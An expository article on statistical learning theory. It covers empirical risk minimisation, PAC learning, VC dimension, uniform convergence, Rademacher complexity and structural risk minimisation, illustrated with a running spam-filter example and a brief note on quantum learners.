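# Empirical risk minimisation and generalisation error: the standard by which classical and quantum learners are judged

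## The learning problem: data, hypotheses and error

Statistical learning theory, a field shared by statistics and computer science, studies how well a rule chosen from a limited set of examples will predict new ones. Its best-known method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which fixes a set of candidate rules, counts the mistakes each makes on the available examples, and keeps a rule with the fewest. The measure of success is the chosen rule's average error on new cases, called the risk or generalisation error. A learner can count a rule's mistakes on the examples but cannot compute its risk, and most of the theory concerns what can be inferred about the risk from that count. Researchers apply the same measure to learning algorithms that run on quantum computers.

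### Data and loss

Suppose a mail provider has a list of 1,000 suspicious words and has written one candidate spam rule for each word in advance. Each rule flags every message that contains its word. The provider also has a pile of old messages that users have marked as spam or legitimate, and must pick one rule to run on tomorrow's mail.

Each old message is an example, a pair (x, y). The input x is the text of the message, and the label y is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail.

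The messages are drawn from a probability distribution D over such pairs, which determines how often each text appears and how often a message with that text is spam. The same text x can have different labels y, because one user may welcome a newsletter that another marks as junk. The provider does not know D. Learning theory assumes as little about D as possible, whereas traditional statistics often starts from an assumed form for the data, such as a normal distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) describe this as a difference of emphasis in *Understanding Machine Learning*.

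The provider has a sample S of m examples, (x₁, y₁) to (xₘ, yₘ). The theory assumes the sample is independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes from the same distribution D and no draw affects any other. It also assumes that future mail comes from D, since otherwise old messages would not be evidence about new ones. This second assumption fails when a spammer rewrites messages to get past the filter.

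A loss function ℓ(h, (x, y)) measures how badly a rule h does on one example (x, y). For yes-or-no labels, the usual choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 if h(x) differs from y and 0 if they agree. To predict a baby's birth weight from ultrasound measurements, one would use the squared difference between the predicted and true weights. For rules that output a probability instead of a label, *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) gives the cross-entropy loss, which grows without limit as the probability assigned to the correct label approaches zero. The definitions below hold for any of these losses, but the examples all use the 0–1 loss.

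### Hypotheses, risk and empirical risk

A hypothesis is a function h from inputs to labels, and the hypothesis class H is the set of hypotheses that the learner fixes before seeing the data. For the mail provider, H has 1,000 members. Ideally, the choice of H reflects some knowledge of the problem (here, that spam tends to reuse certain words).

The risk of a hypothesis is its expected loss on a fresh example from D:

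R(h) = E[ℓ(h, (x, y))], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Under the 0–1 loss this is simply the probability that h mislabels the next message. The empirical risk, or training error, is the average loss on the sample:

R̂(h) = (1/m) · [ℓ(h, (x₁, y₁)) + … + ℓ(h, (xₘ, yₘ))].

If rule 412 mislabels 260 of 2,000 old messages, its empirical risk is 13 per cent. If it would mislabel 14 per cent of all future mail, its risk is 14 per cent. The difference R(h) − R̂(h), here one percentage point, is the generalisation gap.

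Given S, the ERM rule outputs any h in H that minimises R̂(h). Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* describes ERM as an induction principle. The goal is to minimise R, but R depends on the unknown D, so the learner minimises R̂ instead, on the assumption that the resulting hypothesis has a risk close to the minimum. Least squares and maximum likelihood, both standard methods in classical statistics, are instances of ERM.

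That trust is justified for a single rule picked in advance, because the average of R̂(h) over all possible samples is exactly R(h). It can fail when the rule is picked after looking at the sample. Suppose the word list is worthless, so that each of the 1,000 rules is right or wrong on each message as if by an independent coin toss, and suppose the provider has only ten messages. Any given rule labels all ten correctly with probability 1/1,024. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is about 62 per cent, and ERM will then select a rule whose empirical risk is zero but whose risk is one half. With 2,000 messages, there is practically no chance that any rule labels them all correctly. ERM is safe when the sample is large enough for R̂ to be close to R for every hypothesis in the class at once, a condition called uniform convergence.

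### Probably approximately correct learning

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is the standard definition of how good a learner must be to count as having learned. The definition comes in two forms.

The first belongs to the realisable setting, where some hypothesis in H has zero risk:

A class H is PAC learnable if there exist a learning algorithm A and a function m(ε, δ) that satisfy the following condition. For every ε and δ between 0 and 1, and every distribution D under which some member of H has zero risk, if A is given at least m(ε, δ) i.i.d. examples from D, it has probability at least 1 − δ of outputting a hypothesis h with R(h) ≤ ε.

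The agnostic setting drops the assumption that a perfect hypothesis exists. The learner then competes with the best hypothesis in the class:

> A class H is agnostically PAC learnable if some learning algorithm A and function m(ε, δ) satisfy the following condition for every ε and δ between 0 and 1 and every distribution D. Given at least m(ε, δ) i.i.d. examples from D, A outputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis h with R(h) ≤ min R(h′) + ε, where the minimum is over all h′ in H.

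The excess risk, which some statisticians call regret, is R(h) − min R(h′). The mail provider is in the agnostic setting, since no word occurs in every spam message and in no other message.

"Probably" refers to δ, the allowance for an unlucky sample. If 30 per cent of mail is spam, ten random messages contain no spam about 2.8 per cent of the time, and no method could learn much from those ten. "Approximately" refers to ε, the allowance for what even a fair sample leaves out. A type of spam that accounts for one message in 10,000 has an 82 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 2,000, so some small errors are bound to remain. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, if a hundred providers each collected their own sample, on average at least 99 of them would get a filter within five percentage points of the best available rule. δ is the failure rate allowed for the whole procedure, including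 the sampling, rather than a property of the finished filter.

The order of the quantifiers matters because the algorithm and the function m(ε, δ) come before the distribution D. The required number of examples may therefore depend on the class, the accuracy and the confidence, but not on D. In the mail example, the same sample size must suffice for every distribution of mail. The smallest function m(ε, δ) that satisfies the definition is the sample complexity of the class.

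Van der Laan states the same guarantee in the other direction, which is often more convenient. This version fixes the sample size and the permitted probability of failure, then bounds the excess risk. Such a bound is more informative than the asymptotic statements common in statistics, which leave the constants unspecified and may hold only beyond some unknown sample size. It can also control many learners at once if the permitted failure probability is divided among them.

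Any agnostic PAC learner is also a PAC learner in the realisable setting, because the minimum in the second definition is then zero. Definitions differ in what they allow a learner to output. A proper learner must return a member of H, while an improper learner may return any function whose risk meets the target. A provider who takes a majority vote among three of the 1,000 word rules is learning improperly, because the vote is not itself one of those rules. *A Survey of Quantum Learning Theory* (Arunachalam and de Wolf, 2017), for example, allows a PAC learner to return a function outside H but requires an agnostic learner to return a member of H.

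### Three sources of error

Suppose the provider settles on rule 412, with its risk of 14 per cent. That figure has three parts.

Some of this error is unavoidable. If 90 per cent of the messages with a certain text are spam, the best prediction for that text is "spam", which is wrong one time in ten. The function that predicts the more probable label for every x is the Bayes optimal predictor. No function of x has a lower risk, but writing this one down requires knowing D. Let its risk, R*, be 1 per cent.

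The restriction to 1,000 one-word rules accounts for a second part, called the approximation error. If the best of these rules has a risk of 12 per cent, the restriction adds 11 points. The approximation error does not depend on the sample, so collecting more mail will not reduce it.

The remaining 2 points are the estimation error, the price of having a finite sample. The provider chose rule 412 on the evidence of 2,000 messages when another rule on the list was in truth slightly better. For a learner that outputs ĥ, the whole sum reads:

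R(ĥ) = R* + [min R(h) − R*] + [R(ĥ) − min R(h)],

with both minima taken over H. The last bracket is the excess risk again. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David fold the first two terms together and call the result the approximation error, while noting that other authors subtract R* as done here.

Enlarging the class can lower the approximation error but raise the estimation error. Suppose the provider adds a rule for every pair of words on the list, flagging messages that contain both. The class gains 499,500 rules. Its best rule cannot be worse than before and may be much better, so the approximation error falls or stays the same. But with about 500 times as many rules, a mediocre one is more likely to do well on the 2,000 messages by luck, so the estimation error may rise. Much of practical machine learning consists of finding classes that keep both errors tolerable for a particular kind of data.

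PAC guarantees in the agnostic setting bound only the last term. A filter that mislabels one message in seven can satisfy such a guarantee if no other hypothesis in the class does much better.

### A table that memorises its sample

An extreme example of the danger of an over-rich class is a filter that works as a lookup table, storing every training message with its label. It gives a new message the stored label if the text matches exactly, and otherwise labels it "legitimate". If no text in the sample carries two different labels, the table's empirical risk is zero, the lowest possible. But if 30 per cent of future mail is spam and no new message repeats an old one word for word, the table lets all the spam through, so its risk is 30 per cent, the same as with no filter.

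Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a cleaner version in which the risk can be computed exactly. Points fall uniformly on a square of area 2, and the correct label is 1 inside a smaller square of area 1 and 0 outside it. A table that has memorised m points outputs 1 on at most those m points and mislabels the rest of the inner square. Finitely many points have probability zero under a uniform distribution, so the table's risk is exactly one half, however large m is. The table is less artificial than it looks, because a polynomial of high enough degree, with a cut-off at zero, reproduces it.

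The true labelling function also has zero training error on every sample, and its risk is zero. Training error therefore cannot distinguish the best possible hypothesis from one that gives no information about unseen points. Drawing a conclusion from a low training error also requires knowing where the hypothesis came from. ERM can output the table when H contains every function from inputs to labels, but ERM over the 1,000 word rules could never produce it, because the provider wrote those rules before seeing any of the messages. Vapnik makes this point quantitative by showing that zero training error does not guarantee low risk when the sample is small relative to the capacity of the class. He measures capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

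The term "generalisation error" is used in two ways. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use it as a synonym for risk, while other authors use it for the gap between risk and empirical risk. The lookup table and a filter that passes every message both have a risk of 30 per cent, so they are equally bad in the first sense. But the table has a gap of 30 points, while the filter has a gap close to zero because it also gets about 30 per cent of the training messages wrong. In the second sense, the filter therefore generalises almost perfectly. A small gap means that the training error is a good estimate of the risk, but the risk may still be high.

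### Origins of the framework

The statistical approach goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*. They had drafted their results by July 1966 and announced them in 1968, three years before publishing the proofs. Valiant (1984) introduced PAC learning in *A Theory of the Learnable*. His definition is stricter than the modern one: the algorithm must run in polynomial time, a single parameter controls both accuracy and confidence, and the learned program may miss positive cases but must never classify a negative case as positive. Later authors relaxed the last condition, and many now treat running time separately from the number of examples. Haussler (1992) introduced the agnostic form in *Decision theoretic generalizations of the PAC model*, which replaced the 0/1 labels with arbitrary outcomes and the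 count of mistakes with a general loss.

### Quantum vocabulary

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but the state of a qubit is in general a superposition, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, whose amplitudes α and β are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. A register of k qubits has 2ᵏ amplitudes, one for each string of k bits. These amplitudes cannot be read directly, because measuring the register returns a single string, with probability equal to the squared magnitude of its amplitude, and destroys the superposition. Before measuring, the computer applies a circuit, which is a sequence of gates. Each gate is a reversible linear operation on one or a few qubits that keeps the squared magnitudes summing to 1. The Hadamard gate, for example, turns |0⟩ into an equal superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩, so a measurement gives 0 or 1 with probability one half each. Applying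 a second Hadamard gate instead of measuring restores |0⟩ with certainty, because the two contributions to |1⟩ have opposite signs and cancel. Ordinary probabilities cannot cancel in this way because they are never negative. The classical standard of learning still applies to quantum learners. In Arunachalam and de Wolf's comparison of classical and quantum PAC learning, the quantum learner's data may arrive as quantum states, called quantum examples, but its final measurement still yields an ordinary hypothesis h. As in the classical case, the learner succeeds if, for every distribution, the risk of h is within ε of the target with probability at least 1 − δ.

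## Why minimising training error works

Uniform convergence is the condition that makes ERM reliable. The number of messages the mail provider needs to achieve it depends on how quickly a single rule's training error approaches its risk, and on how many rules could, by chance, have a training error well below their risk.

### One rule, then a thousand

Take a single rule h, fixed before any messages arrive. Its losses on the m messages are independent draws with mean R(h), and R̂(h) is their average. The law of large numbers guarantees that this average approaches R(h) eventually, without any indication of how soon. Hoeffding's inequality supplies the rate. For losses between 0 and 1,

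P(|R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²).

With 2,000 messages, the probability of a gap above five percentage points is at most 2e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 11,000. The inequality holds for every distribution D, as long as the loss is bounded. If the losses range from a to b, the exponent becomes −2mε²/(b − a)².

Hoeffding's inequality does not cover the rule ĥ that ERM selects. The provider chose ĥ using the training messages, favouring rules with unusually low losses on them, so the losses of ĥ on those messages are no longer independent draws with mean R(ĥ). The selected rule could therefore make no errors on these messages even if its predictions were coin tosses.

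The remedy is to bound the probability that any rule in the class has a large gap. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is true even when the events are dependent, which matters here because the rules for "lottery" and "jackpot" will often flag the same messages. Adding up Hoeffding's bound over the class gives

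P(some h in H has |R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε) ≤ 2|H|·exp(−2mε²).

The right-hand side is at most δ once m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ)/(2ε²). With 1,000 rules and 2,000 messages, all the gaps are at most 5.5 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence. If the provider adds the 499,500 rules for pairs of words, this bound rises only to 6.8 points, because it depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm.

### From small gaps to small excess risk

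Small gaps are useful because they carry over to the excess risk. Suppose every hypothesis in H has a gap of at most ε/2 on the sample, and let h* be the hypothesis with the lowest risk. Then

R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ R̂(h*) + ε/2 ≤ R(h*) + ε.

The outer inequalities hold because the gap between training error and risk is small for both ĥ and h*. The middle one holds because ĥ minimises training error. The excess risk of ĥ is therefore at most ε. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) puts the same argument in terms of guarantees. Uniform convergence bounds the risk of each hypothesis by its training error plus a margin that is the same for all hypotheses, and ERM picks a hypothesis with the lowest bound.

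Replacing ε with ε/2 in the sample size above gives the requirement for the agnostic setting:

m ≥ 2·ln(2|H|/δ)/ε².

For 1,000 rules, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is 9,765 messages. With 2,000 messages, the guarantee is an excess risk of at most 11 percentage points. Rule 412 was only 2 points worse than the best rule, but the guarantee must also hold for the least favourable distribution of mail.

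Far fewer examples are enough in the realisable setting. Some hypothesis there has zero risk and so makes no mistakes on the sample, which means that ERM also returns a hypothesis with no mistakes. It can fail only if a bad hypothesis, one with risk above ε, labels the whole sample correctly. A given bad hypothesis does this with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the union bound gives a failure probability of at most |H|·e^(−εm), and this is at most δ when

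m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

The following sample sizes come from the two formulas with δ = 0.01.

| Hypotheses in the class | Realisable, ε = 0.05 | Agnostic, ε = 0.05 | Realisable, ε = 0.01 | Agnostic, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 231 | 9,765 | 1,152 | 244,122 |
| 1,000,000 | 369 | 15,292 | 1,843 | 382,277 |

Learning from a class a thousand times larger requires about 60 per cent more examples. Improving accuracy fivefold requires 5 times as many examples in the realisable setting and 25 times as many in the agnostic one.

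The difference between 1/ε and 1/ε² comes from what the learner has to detect. In the realisable setting, one mistake is enough to eliminate a hypothesis, and a hypothesis with risk ε makes its first mistake after 1/ε examples on average. In the agnostic setting, even the best hypothesis makes mistakes, so the learner has to compare error rates. The training error of a rule with risk p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m), where m is the number of examples. For a rule with 30 per cent risk tested on 100 messages, this is 4.6 percentage points, which is enough to hide its advantage over a rule with 35 per cent risk. To detect a difference of ε, the learner needs a standard deviation below ε, which requires m of order p(1 − p)/ε².

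If a hypothesis misclassifies an example with probability p, the variance of its 0–1 loss is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. A bound that allows the same gap between training error and true error for every hypothesis must therefore be wide enough for those that do no better than guessing. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik gives a second bound, in which the gap depends on the training error. Apart from logarithms, this gap shrinks from order 1/√m to order 1/m as the training error falls to zero, where m is the number of training examples.

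### Counting labellings instead of hypotheses

The union bound is useless for an infinite class, and many practical classes are infinite. Suppose a program gives each message a score x, and the provider must choose a cut-off a and flag messages that score above it. Each real number a gives a different rule, so the class is infinite.

This class is nevertheless easy to learn. Let a* be a cut-off with zero risk, and mark an interval on each side of it that contains a fraction ε of all messages. If the sample includes a message from each interval, any cut-off consistent with the sample lies within the two intervals, and its risk is at most ε. The sample misses a given interval with probability at most e^(−εm), so ln(2/δ)/ε examples are enough. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 106 examples are enough, fewer than for the 1,000 word rules.

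One shortcut for the agnostic setting relies on the fact that a computer stores the cut-off a in 64 bits, so there are at most 2⁶⁴ cut-offs. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David recommend this trick for rough estimates. At the same ε and δ, it gives about 40,000 examples with 64-bit numbers and about 22,000 with 32-bit numbers. The learning problem hardly changes between the two, so the number of hypotheses is evidently the wrong quantity to count.

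Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted the ways a class can label a sample. If m messages have m different scores, a cut-off can fall below all of them, above all of them or between two neighbours, so the infinitely many cut-offs produce only m + 1 labellings. The growth function τ(m) is the largest number of labellings that a class can produce on any m points. It cannot exceed 2ᵐ, the number of possible labellings.

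A class shatters a set of k points if it produces all 2ᵏ labellings of them. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. To prove that a class has VC dimension d, we must show that it shatters some set of d points and no set of d + 1 points.

Cut-offs have a VC dimension of 1 because they shatter any single point but no pair of points. A cut-off that flags the lower of two scores also flags the higher, so no cut-off can flag only the lower one.

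An interval classifier labels a point 1 if it lies between two chosen endpoints. Intervals can shatter two points, but no interval can contain the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one, so d = 2.

Half-planes label a point in the plane by which side of a straight line it falls on. They shatter the corners of any triangle, but they cannot shatter any set of four points. If one of the four lies inside the triangle formed by the others, or on a segment between two of them, no line can separate it from the rest. Otherwise the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, and no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, because the two diagonals would have to lie on different sides of the line and yet they cross. Half-planes therefore have d = 3, and half-spaces in n dimensions have d = n + 1.

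In these examples the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this is a coincidence. Consider the rules that label x as 1 wherever sin(θx) is positive, with θ as the only parameter. To shatter two points, take the binary numbers 0.11001 and 0.10101, which are 0.78125 and 0.65625 in decimal. Setting θ to 2π, 4π, 8π and 16π gives the labellings (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Each doubling of θ shifts the binary expansions by one digit, and the label is 1 exactly when the first digit after the point is 0. The digits of k points can encode all 2ᵏ labellings in the same way, and choosing θ selects one of them. The class shatters some set of every size, so its VC dimension is infinite.

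| Class | Parameters | VC dimension | Labellings of 20 points, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Intervals | 2 | 2 | 211 |
| Half-planes | 3 | 3 | 382 |
| Sine waves | 1 | infinite | 1,048,576 |

A finite class H needs at least 2ᵈ members to shatter d points, so its VC dimension d is at most log₂|H|. The class of 1,000 word rules therefore has a VC dimension of at most 9. The VC dimension can also be much lower than log₂|H|, as with a class of a million cut-offs, which has d = 1.

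### The Sauer lemma

The VC dimension controls the growth function at every sample size. By the Sauer lemma, a class with VC dimension d satisfies

τ(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. For m > d + 1 the sum is at most (em/d)ᵈ. The bound is exact for cut-offs and intervals and loose for half-planes, for which it allows 1,351 labellings of 20 points.

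The proof establishes a stronger result, that the number of labellings the class produces on any set C of points is at most the number of subsets of C that it shatters, counting the empty set. No shattered subset has more than d points, so the lemma follows. The proof is by induction on the size of C. Let c be a point in C, let a be the number of labellings of the remaining points, and let b be the number of these that the class can extend to c with either label. Then C has a + b labellings. By the induction hypothesis, the class shatters at least a subsets that leave out c. Likewise, the hypotheses that produce the b labellings shatter at least b subsets of the remaining points. They also shatter each of these subsets with c added, because each of the b labellings can be extended with either label of c. The class therefore shatters at least b subsets containing c, and at least a + b subsets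 in total.

The growth function therefore either equals 2ᵐ for every m or, beyond some point, grows no faster than a power of m. It cannot, for example, grow like 2^√m. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved a version of the lemma for their theory of uniform convergence, Sauer proved it to answer a question from Erdős, and Shelah, with Perles, proved it for use in mathematical logic.

### The ghost sample

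The number of labellings cannot simply replace |H| in the union bound. Two cut-offs that agree on every message in the sample can still have different risks, because risk depends on the whole of D. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by introducing a second sample S′ of m fresh examples, now often called a ghost sample, which exists only in the proof.

Suppose the risk of some hypothesis h differs from its error on the sample S by more than ε. Let S′ be a second, independent sample of the same size m. If m ≥ 2/ε², the law of large numbers for this one hypothesis implies that its error on S′ is within ε/2 of its risk with probability at least one half. When this happens, the error rates of h on S and S′ differ by more than ε/2. The probability that some hypothesis has a gap above ε between risk and error on S is therefore at most twice the probability that some hypothesis has error rates on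 the two samples that differ by more than ε/2, and that difference depends on only 2m points.

On those 2m points the class has at most τ(2m) labellings, so there are at most τ(2m) different patterns of mistakes to consider. Fix one pattern. All the examples come from the same distribution, so one might as well draw the 2m examples first and then split them at random into S and S′. A large difference then requires the random split to put far more of the mistakes into one half than into the other, which has probability at most 2·exp(−mε²/8). The union bound over patterns gives

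P(some h in H has |R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε) ≤ 4·τ(2m)·exp(−mε²/8).

If d is finite, τ(2m) is at most a power of m. The exponential shrinks faster than τ(2m) grows, so uniform convergence holds for every distribution at once. For cut-offs, this gives Glivenko and Cantelli's theorem from the 1930s that the observed distribution of a quantity converges uniformly to its true distribution.

The inequality's constants are poor, though later proofs improved them. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, it requires about 244,000 examples to guarantee the excess risk for cut-offs, six times as many as the crude bound that counts cut-offs as 64-bit numbers. The inequality is useful because it shows how the required number of examples depends on d, which the rounding trick does not show.

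### The fundamental theorem

For yes-or-no labels and the 0–1 loss, all of this comes together in what Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. The following conditions on a class H are equivalent:

- H has finite VC dimension.
- H has uniform convergence, with a sample size that does not depend on D.
- Every ERM rule is a successful agnostic PAC learner for H.
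- H is agnostically PAC learnable.
- Every ERM rule is a successful PAC learner for H in the realisable setting.
- H is PAC learnable in the realisable setting.

Finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence, by the Sauer lemma and the ghost sample argument, and uniform convergence implies that ERM succeeds, by the chain of three inequalities. If ERM succeeds, the class is learnable by definition. To prove that these conditions are equivalent, we still have to show that no algorithm can learn a class of infinite VC dimension.

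Suppose H shatters a set of 2m points and the learner receives m examples. Let D be uniform over the 2m points, and label each point by a fair coin toss. Since H shatters the set, some hypothesis in H matches whatever labels come up, so the setting is realisable. The learner sees at most half of the points, and their labels carry no information about the others, so it errs on each unseen point with probability one half. Its average risk is therefore at least 1/4, and some labelling must be at least as bad as the average. For that labelling, the learner's risk is 1/8 or more with probability at least 1/7. If the VC dimension is infinite, H shatters sets of every size, so this bound holds however large m is. The no-free-lunch theorem is this result for the class of all functions.

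A noisy version of this construction gives the 1/ε² factor in the agnostic setting. The distribution D is spread evenly over d shattered points, and each point's label is the toss of a biased coin that shows one side with probability 1/2 + 4ε. To predict well, the learner must find out which way most of the coins lean. The best method is a majority vote at each point. Detecting a lean of order ε takes about 1/ε² tosses, so d coins require a total of order d/ε². Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that, for every algorithm given fewer than d/(512ε²) examples, there is a distribution under which its excess risk is at least ε with probability at least 1/8.

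Predicting a single coin is enough to show how δ affects the number of examples needed. If H contains rules that give some point different labels, no algorithm can meet the agnostic target for every distribution with fewer than ln(1/(4δ))/(2ε²) examples. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is about 644 examples. The corresponding guarantee for the 1,000 word rules required 9,765, so part of that number is unavoidable and part may be due to a loose bound in the proof.

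With the best known upper bounds, the sample complexity in the agnostic setting is, up to constant factors,

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

In the realisable setting, the number of examples needed in the worst case lies between (d + ln(1/δ))/ε and (d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε, up to constant factors. The extra factor ln(1/ε) in the upper bound comes from the guarantee for ERM. In the agnostic setting, no learner can improve on ERM's worst-case sample size by more than a constant factor.

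*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* describes uniform convergence as a "wysiwyg" ("what you see is what you get") guarantee that the training error is a good indication of the risk. By the fundamental theorem, a class of yes-or-no rules is learnable only if it has this guarantee. Learnability and uniform convergence are similarly equivalent for regression with the squared or absolute loss, but not for learning problems in general. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point to some problems that are learnable without uniform convergence, and to some in which ERM fails but another method works.

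### When empirical risk minimisation is consistent

The fundamental theorem concerns guarantees that hold for all distributions at a fixed sample size. An older question is whether ERM converges to the best hypothesis under one particular distribution as the sample grows. A method with this property is consistent. Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, presents the answer as the "key theorem" of the subject. If the loss is bounded, ERM is consistent under D if and only if, for every ε > 0,

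P(max [R(h) − R̂(h)] > ε) → 0 as m → ∞,

where the maximum (strictly, the supremum) is over all h in H.

This one-sided condition rules out hypotheses whose training error is far below their true error, because ERM could choose one of them. A hypothesis whose training error is too high does no harm unless it is the best one, and the law of large numbers makes that unlikely for a single fixed hypothesis in a large sample. Vapnik's earlier *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* states the condition with the absolute value of the gap between the two errors, which is stronger than ERM needs.

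The theorem also depends on a definition of consistency that excludes trivial successes. Suppose one hypothesis has a lower loss than all the others on every possible example. ERM will always correctly choose it, even if the training errors of the others are poor estimates of their risks. Vapnik therefore requires strict consistency. For every number c, if any hypotheses have risk at least c, the lowest training error among them must converge in probability to the lowest risk among them. Setting c above the risk of the dominant hypothesis excludes it, so the hypotheses that remain must meet the condition without it.

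This requirement also excludes non-trivial cases. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) constructs learning problems, more general than classification, in which ERM finds nearly the best hypothesis although uniform convergence fails. ERM is not strictly consistent in these problems, so they do not contradict the key theorem. But they are not contrived in the way the dominant hypothesis is. The thesis concludes that, outside classification, uniform convergence is sufficient but far from necessary for ERM to succeed.

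For yes-or-no rules, one can check uniform convergence by counting labellings. Let N(S) be the number of labellings that H produces on the sample S. Vapnik and Chervonenkis called the average of ln N(S) over samples of size m drawn from D the entropy of the class. They proved that two-sided uniform convergence holds under D if and only if the entropy divided by m tends to zero as m grows. Because the entropy depends on D, a class of infinite VC dimension can satisfy this condition for some distributions. For instance, if the scores of messages take only ten values, the sine-wave rules produce at most 1,024 labellings of any sample, so the ratio tends to zero.

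Vapnik's overview adds two stronger conditions. The first is that the logarithm of the average of N(S), divided by m, tends to zero. The probability of an excess risk above ε then falls exponentially in m. In 1999 he listed as open whether this condition is necessary for such fast convergence. The second is that ln τ(m)/m tends to zero. ERM is then consistent and converges fast under every distribution, and no weaker condition gives consistency under every distribution. By the Sauer lemma, the second condition is equivalent to finite VC dimension.

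### Rademacher complexity

The VC dimension takes no account of the data at hand. Rademacher complexity is a measure of capacity that a learner can in principle compute from the sample. Draw m random signs σ₁, …, σₘ, each +1 or −1 with probability one half, and define

Rad(S) = (1/m) · E[max (σ₁ℓ(h, (x₁, y₁)) + … + σₘℓ(h, (xₘ, yₘ)))],

where the maximum is over h in H and the expectation is over the signs. The signs split the sample at random into two parts, and the sum is the difference between the total losses of h on the two parts. Rad(S) measures how large a difference the class can produce if one may choose h after seeing the split. A single hypothesis cannot adapt to the split, and its Rademacher complexity is zero. A class that shatters the sample can be wrong on every example with a plus sign and right on all the others, so under the 0–1 loss it reaches 1/2.

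The ghost-sample argument carries over. The expected value of the largest R(h) − R̂(h) is at most twice the expected value of Rad(S). For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2·Rad(S) + 4·√(2·ln(4/δ)/m) for every h in H.

Every quantity on the right-hand side except δ comes from the sample. When Rad(S) = 1/2, the bound exceeds 1 and is therefore vacuous, as expected for a class that can fit any labels.

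This bound contains the earlier one. A lemma of Massart limits the Rademacher complexity of a finite set of loss patterns by the logarithm of their number, and the Sauer lemma limits the number. The lecture notes *Crash course on learning theory, part 1* combine the two into

Rad(S) ≤ √(2d·ln(em/d)/m).

A finer argument due to Dudley, known as chaining, removes the logarithm and yields the d/ε² of the fundamental theorem.

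Rademacher complexity also works for losses that take values other than 0 and 1, and there it can give much better bounds than the VC dimension. For linear functions whose weight and input vectors have length at most 1, the lecture notes give a Rademacher complexity of at most 2/√m, regardless of the number of dimensions, whereas the VC dimension of half-spaces rises with every dimension added. The notes add that this advantage can be lost if each of n features is scaled separately to lie between −1 and 1, because the inputs can then have length √n and the bound can grow with the dimension. This does not happen if each input has only a few non-zero features, as when the features are the words of a dictionary and the inputs are short articles.

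Current work refines Rademacher complexity further by applying it only to hypotheses whose risk is close to the minimum, since ERM is unlikely to choose the others. Van der Laan builds a guide to ERM around this localised version. The excess risk of ĥ is at most its generalisation gap minus that of the best hypothesis. If a small excess risk implies that the two hypotheses have similar losses on most examples, this difference varies little from sample to sample. A smaller bound on the excess risk then leads to a still tighter one, and the argument can be repeated until the bound stops improving. Under this condition, the excess risk can fall faster than 1/√m even when no hypothesis is perfect.

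### Choosing among nested classes

So far we have assumed that the class is given. Choosing one is difficult, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) illustrate in *Statistical Learning Theory* with an experiment that records the weight of some objects and the force needed to pull each across a rough surface. A straight line passes near all the measurements, while a complicated curve passes through every one and so has lower training error. A physicist would still prefer the line because the measurements are unlikely to fall so close to a line by chance.

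Structural risk minimisation, which Vapnik introduced alongside ERM, turns this preference into a procedure. The learner fixes in advance a sequence of nested classes H₁ ⊂ H₂ ⊂ H₃ …, each with a larger capacity than the last. It runs ERM in each class and adds that class's bound on the gap to the training error as a penalty. It then keeps the hypothesis with the lowest sum, which Vapnik calls the guaranteed risk.

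The bounds have to hold for all the classes together, so the learner applies the union bound again, but divides the permitted failure probability δ unequally among the classes. Class number n gets w(n)·δ, where the weights w(n) add up to at most 1.

Suppose the provider considers three sets of rules, which use one word, up to two words and up to three words. It gives the sets equal weights, has 2,000 training messages and chooses δ = 0.01. The training errors below are invented, but the penalties follow from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound.

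| Class | Number of rules | Lowest training error | Penalty | Guaranteed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 1,000 | 13.0% | 5.8 points | 18.8% |
| Up to two words | 500,500 | 11.0% | 7.0 points | 18.0% |
| Up to three words | 166,667,500 | 10.5% | 8.0 points | 18.5% |

ERM over the largest class would choose a three-word rule. Structural risk minimisation chooses a rule from the second class, because adding a third word lowers the training error by half a point but raises the penalty by one point.

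The classes can be infinite, and there can be infinitely many of them. Rules that label a number x by the sign of a polynomial of degree n have VC dimension n + 1. The class of all such rules, of every degree, has infinite VC dimension, so by the fundamental theorem it is not PAC learnable. Structural risk minimisation can still learn it in a weaker sense. Given enough examples, the learner will probably do nearly as well as any chosen polynomial, but the number of examples needed depends on that polynomial's degree. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David calculate that, if class n has VC dimension n, not knowing the right class in advance requires at most a constant times ln(2n)/ε² extra examples.

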